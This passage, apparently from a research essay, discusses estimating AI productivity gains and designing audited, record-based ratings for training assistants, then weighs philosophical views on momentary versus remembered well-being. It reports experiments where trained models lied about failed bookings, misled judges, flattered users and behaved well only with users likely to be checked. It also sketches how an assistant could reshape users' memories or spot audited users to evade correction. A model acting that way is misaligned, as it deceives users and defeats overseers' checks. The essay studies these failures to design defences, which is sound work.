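Another approach is to ignore what people say and count what they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its projects as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to work out what that implies. If research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and the everything else stays constant, then

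gain in output = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M at 8 and β at one half, the gain is about 2.8.

This estimate doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold increase by the middle of that range, 1.83, leaves a 4.4-fold increase and a gain of about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that hardly matters. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers elsewhere who use AI write much more code without a matching increase in the software they release.

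Anthropic's staff estimated a higher gain in their own output, a median of 4 times, in a March 2026 survey that Kwa mentions. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) said such results were little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the way the questions were framed, and how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

In the autumn METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, or from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. A company's internal records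 may be better than anyone's recollection and still be of little use to people who have to take them on trust.

All these figures compare work done with AI to work done without it, and the researchers used different sources for the no-AI baseline. The table converts the two trials' results into speeds, so 19% more time becomes 0.84 times the speed.

| Figure | Where the comparison without AI comes from | Result |
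|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | Other tasks, picked at random and done by hand | 0.84 times the speed |
| Second experiment | The same, but without the tasks people withheld | 1.22 times (returning developers), 1.04 times (new ones) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | A language model's estimate | 1.5 to 13 times the speed on tasks done with AI |
| Survey, early 2026 | The worker's own estimate | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
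| Merged code, mid-2026 | Past output and an assumed share of coding time | About 2.5 times the output |

Part of the increase over time probably reflects better tools, and the improvement may be large. But the method also changes from row to row, and the later methods rely more on estimates and assumptions, so the later figures may be less trustworthy.

### Comparing two assistants

METR's latest design no longer compares AI help with working by hand. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, all participants had to make the same model-training program run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

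Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, because METR chose the task and no one had to work without AI. The researchers could judge progress by how fast the program ran, so they didn't have to ask anyone how much time the AI had saved. However, the result covers only one task and measures one model's advantage over another, so it would not show whether both models had slowed people down compared with working by hand.

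## Using the records in ratings that train an assistant

METR could judge its latest participants by how fast a program ran, a measurement that nobody can exaggerate. Most help can't be measured this way, so developers who want to train an assistant on long-term results will have to rely largely on what people say. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose turning measures of how people fare over months of AI use into rewards or limits for training. They note that current methods consider only immediate preferences.

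Delayed ratings would remove the user's forecast from the reward, as the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues did. But the reward would then depend on the user's memory, which an assistant that is still talking to the user can affect.

### The route through recollection

The reward from a delayed rating depends on three things:

reward = f(outcome, records, recollection)

When the rating is a remembered one, the rater sees no records. Everything the assistant writes before the rating can affect the outcome, the recollection or both, and training favours any change that raises the reward. For a small change in the assistant's behaviour,

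change in reward = effect through outcome + effect through records + effect through recollection

If a change affects only what people remember, the first two terms are zero and the reward still rises.

Suppose Mara rates help on a scale from 1 to 5 using this rule, where h is the hours the program saves her each week and m is the hours she remembers the assistant promising:

rating = 3 + 0.5 × (h − m)

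The program saves her two hours a week, but she remembers a promise of five, so her rating would be 1.5. In week 11 she asks the assistant how to print a quarterly report. It explains, and adds that the program is saving her about two hours, "as I said at the start". If she believes this, the promise she remembers, m, falls to two hours and her rating rises to 3. To raise her rating as much by improving the outcome, the assistant would have to help her save five hours a week.

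The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this. Some replies will happen to contain a remark like that one, and if the people who read them give higher ratings, training will make such remarks more common. An assistant that talks to Mara only on the first day has less ability to influence her later rating, because it doesn't know how things will turn out. It can still end on a compliment she will remember, or word its promise so loosely that any result seems to fit.

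No one appears to have trained an assistant on ratings that people gave from memory weeks later, so the argument about what such training would do has not been tested directly. But researchers have often observed the step that argument depends on, in which a model becomes better at winning approval without becoming more helpful.

### What models have learned from user feedback

Two 2024 experiments showed this pattern in small models that are now old. In one, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs up and down from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs down when told about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

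The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. This experiment is the closest to Mara's case because users gave their ratings after acting on the advice, although Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

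Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They could see the passage and were paid more for correct decisions. After the model's training, judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although it was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. A second model, trained to write programs, produced faulty code that still passed the judges' own tests.

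A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked it, though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, but the update changed several things at once, so the case can't establish how much they contributed.

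*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the chatbot characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes two problems with using thumbs as a training target. People tend to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying thank you and good night, so a model that predicts thumbs gives flattery a high score. People also seldom reward a clarifying question, only the answer that follows it, so the model scores a long answer above a useful question. The characters' developers now use thumbs to help rank candidate answers for the training data, and no longer consider them suitable as a direct target.

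Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

In the newest of these experiments, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied who receives the flattery. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give emotional support to simulated users, with each user's emotional state as the reward. Some users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were at fault in a dispute. The community had given a verdict on each post.

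For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers, the model cleared people who were at fault 3 to 4 points more often. The rate rose almost as much for people who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no such request (13 points). When the model could read each user's goal during training, it learned to side with nearly all the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and to side with other people at fault less often than before.

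### What each record closes, and what it leaves open

Momentary reports record how the weeks felt before anyone knows how they will end. A remark in week 11 can't change the frustration score that Mara gave in week 4. The assistant can still affect her mood when the prompt arrives, especially if the app sends it just after a conversation. The flattery in Zhang's experiment is direct evidence that training on momentary feelings can go wrong, at least with simulated users. Real users also gave more thumbs up than usual to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues judged likely to mislead them. It is unknown whether an assistant would learn to cheer people up in time for a prompt several hours later. Sending prompts at random times makes that harder, provided the assistant can't see the schedule.

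The log preserves what each side wrote, so once Mara reads the 80%, the claim that the assistant promised two hours has no effect. But the assistant can still write with a later reader in mind. On the first day it could put the 80% in its own sentence and mention four paragraphs later that results depend on careful setup. Mara would probably skim past the caveat at the time, then read it in week 12 as fair warning. Wen and colleagues observed models becoming more convincing to people who had the full text in front of them. Those people read the text immediately, so it is an inference that training would also produce text aimed at readers three months later.

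Registering a prediction fixes the claim and the test, but it doesn't catch claims that are too vague to fail or that are literally true but misleading. In the *Machine Bullshit* experiments, Liang and colleagues found that training for immediate satisfaction made models use more "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. They also found more *paltering*, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

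Those models also made more bold false claims, which a registry would catch. If developers penalised only the claims that failed, training might shift the models from false claims to vague ones, much as filtering out lies about bookings led to subtler steering. This is a prediction, since no one trained those models against a registry. The assistant could also steer the outcome towards its own forecast, which a record of the forecast can't prevent.

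Finally, all these records miss uses that nobody sampled. In one version of Williams and colleagues' experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change. If 2% of conversations are harmful, 200 random checks will find four on average and will find none about 2% of the time. For something as rare as severe reality distortion was in Anthropic's data, 200 checks would find no cases 86% of the time.

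### A combined protocol

The gaps are different for each record, so using the records together leaves less room than using any one of them. A developer could combine them in this order:

1. Register the forecasts. Mara enters her own estimate before she reads the assistant's, and a program registers every claim of a benefit that the assistant makes.
2. Sample a few moments. An app prompts her about once a week at a random time, whether or not she is using the assistant.
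3. Keep the log outside the assistant's control. A separate service copies each message as it is sent and stores a fingerprint of the file. The assistant can't edit the copy, and it can't see the registry or her answers to the prompts.
4. Take the remembered rating. In week 12 Mara rates the help from memory on a screen outside the chat, without advance notice of the date.
5. Show the records. She sees both forecasts beside the measured result, then the conversation, then her momentary reports.
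6. Take the record-informed rating. She rates the help again and notes what changed her mind.

The third step matters most for assistants that work as agents with access to a user's files and email. An agent that can tidy a folder could also delete or reword a record there, even if training has never rewarded it for doing so.

Each person gives the remembered rating first so that the developer gets both scores from the same person, although this may make the measured difference between the scores slightly too small.

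The last two steps take a lot of time. If each person spent ten minutes reading their conversations, 10,000 people would need almost 1,700 hours in total, while 200 people would need about 33. The developer can therefore collect remembered ratings from everyone and record-informed ratings from a random subset, called the *audit*.

### Correcting the average

A *correction* is one person's record-informed rating minus the same person's remembered rating. The estimate of what everyone would have said after seeing the records is

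estimate = mean of all remembered ratings + mean correction in the audit

Suppose 10,000 people give remembered ratings that average 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The developer audits 200 of them and finds a mean correction of −1.1, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The corrected average is estimated at 7.2 − 1.1, or 6.1.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Survey statisticians have long known the version for averages as the *difference estimator*. Here the remembered rating takes the place of the prediction. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true average by chance, is

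standard error = √(variance of corrections / n + variance of remembered ratings / N)

where n is the number of audits and N the number of remembered ratings. The first term is 4.0 / 200, or 0.02. If remembered ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the second is 6.25 / 10,000, or about 0.0006, which hardly matters. The standard error is about 0.14, so a 95% interval runs from about 5.8 to 6.4.

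The developer could instead average only the 200 record-informed ratings. If those have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is 2.5 / √200, or about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.14 would take about 300 audits, so the 10,000 remembered ratings add roughly as much precision as 100 extra audits would.

That gain depends on how closely the two ratings agree. With these standard deviations, they correlate at 0.68. If the correlation were below 0.5, the corrections would vary more than the record-informed ratings, and the developer would do better to use the audits alone. In the Estonian study by Mill and colleagues, people's memories of their feelings over two weeks correlated below 0.5 with records made at the time. Two ratings from the same person within half an hour should agree more closely, but a developer should check the correlation before relying on this method.

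Angelopoulos and colleagues call the trusted measurements a gold standard, but a rating informed by records falls short of one. Mara still knows the outcome when she reads the log, and a persuasive log can still sway her. The audit removes only the errors that the records can expose.

### Why the audit must be random

Applying the audit's mean correction to everyone else is reasonable only if the audited people are like the others. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 users talked to the assistant again shortly before rating it, and their memories became much too favourable. If their mean correction is −3.5 and the mean for the other 8,000 is −0.5, the overall mean is −1.1.

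Now suppose the developer asks for volunteers. One in five of the 8,000 agrees, but only one in ten of the 2,000, perhaps because they are happy with the assistant and see no reason to check. The 1,800 volunteers would have a mean correction of about −0.83, and the estimate would be 6.4 instead of 6.1. The standard error would be smaller because there are nine times as many volunteers as people in the random audit, but the estimate would still be wrong. A random draw has the same weakness if many of the people drawn refuse.

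Random selection can give some people a higher chance of being chosen than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which combines AI ratings of every item with human ratings of some, points out that the developer sets these chances and so knows them exactly. The developer could audit 100 people from each group. A plain average of the 200 corrections would be −2.0, which is far too low, but weighting each group by its share of users gives 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−3.5), or −1.1 again.

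Uneven sampling is also the best way to look for rare failures. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on checking labels that an AI model has assigned, explains that wrongly flagged cases are easy to find because the flagged group is small. Missed cases are a few per cent of the very large unflagged group, so a random sample of it turns up mostly correct labels. The paper recommends sampling both groups and focusing the checks of unflagged cases where misses are likely. For AI help, those might be conversations that involved a large purchase or a confidently stated number but drew no complaint. The paper also recommends that auditors not know the outcome, and only an outside reader of Mara's log could meet that condition.

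A developer can also audit in two rounds, using the first to decide which groups to check more heavily in the second. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), pooling the two rounds can bias the result, because the first round's findings determined the size of the second. The estimate stays unbiased if the developer draws the second round uniformly at random from the people in each group who weren't in the first, and uses it to estimate only the ratings of people who weren't in the first.

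Each new version of the assistant needs its own audits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not hold for another. An assistant trained on remembered ratings is especially likely to need a larger correction. With 200 audits for each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.20, so the developer couldn't reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 0.4.

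Changes in the correction between versions are also informative. In the twelfth version of the CharacterFlywheel model, the reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Average use among people who used the chatbots at all fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a wide gap between the two preference rates as a warning. A correction that grows from −1.1 to −2.0 between versions would be a similar warning, because it would mean that remembered ratings were moving further from what people think after seeing the records.

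### From an average to a reward

The corrected average can show which version is better, but training needs a reward for each conversation. If R is the remembered rating, Q the record-informed one and π the chance of an audit, the developer could use

reward = R + (A / π) × (Q − R)

where A is 1 if the person is audited and 0 if not. Because A equals 1 with probability π, the average reward over many random draws is R + (Q − R), which is just Q. On average, then, the assistant trains on record-informed ratings, although most people never give one, and changing someone's memory earns nothing unless it also changes the rating they give after seeing the records.

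The corrections add noise. With 200 audits among 10,000 people, π is 0.02, so the formula multiplies every correction by 50. A correction of −1.1 becomes −55 on a scale that ends at 10. Auditing one conversation in five would cut the multiplier to 5 but require ten times as many audits. A developer could also train a model to predict the correction from the conversation, but the assistant might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

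### If the assistant can tell who is audited

The method fails if the assistant can recognise audited users. Suppose it gives the 200 audited users an accurate account of its earlier advice, and they rate the help 6.1 both before and after seeing the records. It leads the other 9,800 to remember the help as better than it was, so they rate it 7.2 but would have said 6.1 if they had seen the records. The mean remembered rating across all users is 7.18 and the mean correction from the audit is zero, so the estimate is about 7.2. The audit would find no error, and the reward would include almost all of the 1.1 points the assistant gained by manipulating users' memories.

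In this example, 2% of users are audited. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to single out the same share of users from cues in the conversation. An assistant could identify audited users in the same way if they had signed up for a study, received extra prompts or mentioned to the assistant that a researcher would be calling.

Zhang and colleagues' model sided selectively with validation-seekers when it could read users' goals, and became more lenient with everyone when it couldn't. This suggests that hiding the audit would not by itself make an assistant honest. But any habit of improving users' memories of its help would then reach the audited users too, where the correction would expose it and the reward formula would penalise it.

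The simplest way to hide who will be audited is to choose the 200 people after all 10,000 have given their remembered ratings, because nobody can reveal the choice before it is made. The developer would have to register forecasts, send prompts and keep logs for everyone, and would hold 10,000 people's conversations to show 200 people their own. Storing each log on the user's device would reduce the loss of privacy.

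Participants would still know they were in the scheme. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging the conversation. An assistant might also detect the difference and behave better with these 10,000 people than with the millions of users outside the scheme. No audit within the scheme could detect that.

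## When a later judgement should overrule the record

The audit formula treats every difference between Mara's two ratings as an error in her memory. That is fair if she changes her rating because she had forgotten the assistant's 80%. But suppose that struggling with the program has taught her to read her own accounts, and by week 12 she knows which products lose money and why she runs short of cash every March. She accurately remembers her frustration, which averaged 3.5 out of 10 in her momentary reports and was 7 on the day of the crash, but she says the frustrating weeks were worth it.

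Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which of these judgements is the standard for the other.

### The case for the moments

Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe two selves. The *experiencing self* lives through each moment. If a moment lasts up to three seconds, a waking day has about 20,000 of them, and nearly all disappear. The *remembering self* judges the experience afterward and answers when someone asks how a holiday was.

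Kahneman and Riis think the remembering self is sometimes wrong. Someone enjoys a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise, and says afterwards that the noise ruined the whole experience. It ruined only the memory, because the half-hour of pleasure had already happened. Memory can also lead people to choose more pain, as when people in the cold-water experiment were more willing to repeat the longer trial.

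Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, argued that the value of a period should instead be the sum of its moments:

total = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, and T is the length of the period. The reports are subjective, but a fixed rule adds them up, which is why Kahneman called the result *objective happiness*.

The rule assumes that the order of the feelings doesn't matter and that every moment counts equally. Kahneman and Riis argue that the order of events matters because it changes how people feel, and the sum already includes those feelings. Tennis is worse after a heavy lunch than before it, for example, and the sum reflects that. Similarly, a graduation matters more than other days because people look forward to it and remember it, and those moments count too. On this view, Mara's satisfaction in week 12 adds a good moment to the total but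 doesn't improve week 3.

A painful period of learning can still prove worthwhile if frustration is added up over a long enough time. Suppose Mara's frustration averaged 2 over ten hours a week with her paper ledger, and 3.5 over eight hours a week with the program. Her weekly total rises from 20 points to 28, so after twelve weeks she is 96 points worse off. If her frustration then settles at 1, her weekly total falls to 8 points, 12 fewer than with the ledger, and she makes up the loss in another eight weeks. A researcher who stopped at week 12 would conclude that the program had been bad for her.

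This arithmetic assumes that Mara's scores mean the same thing throughout. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that people's neutral point stays the same. Someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may no longer enjoy tuna as much. Mara's 3 in week 1 may not represent the same amount of frustration as her 3 in week 12.

Overall judgements have the same difficulty, perhaps more so. In the surveys that Kahneman and Riis discuss, the French were less satisfied with their lives than Americans by about half a standard deviation, the same size as the gap in satisfaction between unemployed and employed Americans. The French also described themselves as less healthy, yet lived three years longer. Kahneman and Riis suspected that much of the difference came from how people in each country answer such questions.

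Even so, they gave up Kahneman's earlier view that overall evaluations are just flawed measures of momentary happiness. People base decisions on these evaluations and care deeply about the story of their lives. Kahneman later went further, saying in a 2018 interview quoted by Mitrouchev that people want to be satisfied with their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. He also told Conversations with Tyler, an interview series, that this was one reason he had left the field.

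### What people would do again

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, tested whether experience or memory better predicts what people want to repeat. They followed 41 students for about eight weeks. Two weeks before spring break and again just before it, the students predicted how much they would enjoy their trip and how strongly they would feel emotions such as joy and irritation. During the trip, which lasted eight days on average, a handheld computer prompted them to answer the same questions at seven random moments a day. The students answered from memory a few days after returning and again four weeks after the break. A week after that, the researchers asked them whether, knowing what they now knew, they would take the same trip again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

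The students expected and remembered a better trip than they had reported during it, by more than 0.6 standard deviations. They also expected and remembered more unpleasant feelings. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people overlook the neutral moments between the notable ones.

Reports made during the trip and later memories of it both correlated with wanting to go again, the memories more strongly. When the researchers put predictions, reports and memories into one statistical model, only the memories still predicted wanting to go again, even though the average of the reports combined dozens of answers and was therefore the more reliable measure. What happened on the trip still mattered, because it strongly influenced the memories.

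The design may have favoured memory. The last recollection and the answer about going again were both overall judgements made about a week apart, so the same passing opinion could have affected both. With only 41 people, the researchers could also have missed a small direct effect of the momentary reports. And the students only said whether they wanted to go again, without booking another trip.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study directly. *Memory underpinnings of future intentions* builds on it by examining which kinds of memory make people want to see a film's sequel. *Affective Determinants of Physical Activity*, a review of research on exercise, finds the theory compelling but the data limited. Mitrouchev also thinks researchers lack significant evidence that people's choices differ from what makes them happiest. If they don't differ, the dispute would matter less in practice.

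If the result holds for AI help, Mara's remembered rating is the better guide to whether she will ask the assistant for advice again, though it may be a poor guide to whether she should. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, propose that people learn little from experience because their expectations, choices and memories agree with one another. Someone who expects an assistant to be helpful will choose it, remember it as helpful and choose it again. Only a record made at the time could reveal any disappointing sessions in between.

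### The case for looking back

The philosophical objection to objective happiness, which doesn't depend on what people choose next, is that a sum of moments leaves out how events are related. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a period depends on these relations. He imagines two lives with equal amounts of momentary well-being. One rises from a deprived childhood to a contented old age, and the other declines from a blissful childhood to misery. He thinks most people would call the first life better.

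Velleman applies the same idea to misfortune. One person suffers a tragedy and learns from it, while another suffers the same tragedy and then reads an encyclopedia. The two could be equally well off at every moment, but the first has made the tragedy part of a story of progress. Velleman says this *redeems* the misfortune, though it was just as bad at the time.

The same could be true of a student who hates a statistics course and later builds a career on it, or of Mara's evenings with the program. If her accountant had explained the accounts in an afternoon, the evenings would have been a waste. She came to understand her business by sorting out the program's mistakes, so they weren't wasted, but her 7 for the day of the crash is still correct.

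Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, objects that adding up momentary ratings overrides the person's own view of what matters. Researchers ask people about their happiness because they consider each person the best judge of it, but then weight every moment equally, whether or not the person agrees. A mountaineer may look back on a long, gruelling climb as the best time of his life. Someone who was thrilled by a rival's failure may later be ashamed and decide that the thrill wasn't happiness. Neither person could have made that judgement when prompted for a rating at the time.

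But later judgements change too. Alexandrova acknowledges research in which people's reports of their life satisfaction varied with the weather and the order of the questions. In the meals study by Villinger and colleagues, people remembered the same eight days more favourably after four weeks than they had right after the study. So anyone who takes the later judgement as the standard must also decide when to ask for it.

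People can also be glad for bad reasons. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) imagines a drug that makes people choose terribly and feel happy with their choices, and an expedition that produces misleading evidence of an important discovery. People would be glad they took the drug or went on the expedition, but that is not a reason to do either. A flattering assistant could likewise lead users to make bad choices and feel happy with them, or give them misleading evidence that they have achieved something.

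### Judging with the facts

A third standard is the judgement people would make if they knew the relevant facts, including what they had reported at the time. Alexandrova discusses a case from the philosopher Sumner in which a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her. Once she finds out, she may decide that she was happy but not doing well, or that she was neither. Alexandrova argues that this is her decision to make, and that it would be arbitrary to exclude a fact just because she learned it later.

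This standard works best when pleasant advice turns out to be harmful. Suppose an assistant praises a man's weak business plan, and a year later he has lost his savings. His reports during the conversation would be very positive, though reports collected over the whole year would include his distress. Looking back, he might blame the economy and remember the assistant fondly. In the conversations Anthropic studied, people who had acted on a false belief mostly went on believing it. If he learned how weak the plan had been, he could see that the praise had harmed him.

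| Case | Sum of the moments | Judgement looking back | Judgement with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful study that proves worthwhile | Bad at first, good if the benefits last long enough | Usually good | Good, if the person accepts how bad it was |
| Pleasant advice that proves harmful | Good until the harm begins | Good if the person never connects the two | Bad |
| Mara | Bad at week 12, possibly good by week 20 | Good | Good for what she learned, poor for the forecast |

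Alexandrova leaves open how much people need to know before their judgement counts as informed. Learning the facts may also not change their judgement. According to Wirtz and colleagues, people in the cold-water experiment still preferred to repeat the longer trial after the researchers had explained how the trials differed. Perhaps they had considered the extra 30 seconds and didn't mind them, or perhaps their memory of the trials influenced them more than the explanation did.

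Harman raises another problem, which remains even when the later judgement is reasonable and well informed. A girl who has a baby at 14 will love the child and be glad that he exists. That doesn't show that she should have had a baby at 14, and if she had waited, she would have been glad she waited. Similarly, if the assistant had told Mara to hire a bookkeeper, she might now be just as glad to have her evenings free. Her gladness is good evidence that the twelve weeks were worth something to her, but weaker evidence that the assistant gave her the best advice available.

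Alexandrova thinks the right standard depends on the purpose. For a painful medical procedure, the sum of how each moment felt may be the right measure, because little matters except the pain. By the same reasoning, reports made in the moment would suit a chatbot meant to calm people during a panic attack, but they would be a poor standard for bookkeeping advice, which people put up with for its later benefits.

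### What records can correct

The records can correct Mara's memory of what the assistant said, how often she was frustrated and what she had forecast. But if she says the weeks were worth it because she now understands her accounts, the records can't prove her wrong, since she is saying what she values now.

A record can still undermine her reason. Suppose she says it was worth it because the program saves her five hours a week, but the timer shows only two. She should have a chance to reconsider, and she may decide that two hours are enough. A rating screen should therefore ask separately about what the assistant claimed, how the weeks felt, and what the help is worth to her now, with a reason for the last answer. Developers can check the first two answers against the records but should leave the third to her.

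Alexandrova suggests something similar, an interview in which people review their momentary record and update it in light of their values. Nobody knows how much such a review changes their judgement. Leertouwer and colleagues examined studies in which patients saw summaries of their own momentary reports. None of the studies had measured the patients' view of the same experiences both before and after they saw the summary, which Leertouwer and colleagues recommend. They also point out that if a patient rejects the summary, either the patient or the summary could be wrong.

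Old reports may also tie people to a view they had good reason to leave. If Mara sees that she called the program a waste of time in week 3, she may lower her rating just to be consistent. The evidence for this is indirect, from experiments on choices. In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, people rated holiday destinations twice and chose between them. Among people who were reminded of their choices, ratings of the rejected destinations fell after difficult choices. Ratings shifted more when people chose after the first rating than when they chose after the second, so the shift wasn't just a preference they already had.

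Hiding the record might not prevent this. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a difficult choice still affected people's ratings of smells a week later, even when they had forgotten which smell they had chosen. Some of Mara's fondness for the program may also come from having chosen it. But these experiments involved minor preferences, and they don't show that an old frustration score would have the same influence as a choice.

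Researchers could test whether raters' old opinions unduly influence their later ratings by showing every rater the conversation and the measured result, but showing only a random half their old opinions of the help. If that half gave ratings closer to their old opinions without mentioning any additional facts, the influence would probably be undue. The rating screen could then leave the old opinions out, or show them with their dates and tell raters that their new answers don't have to match.
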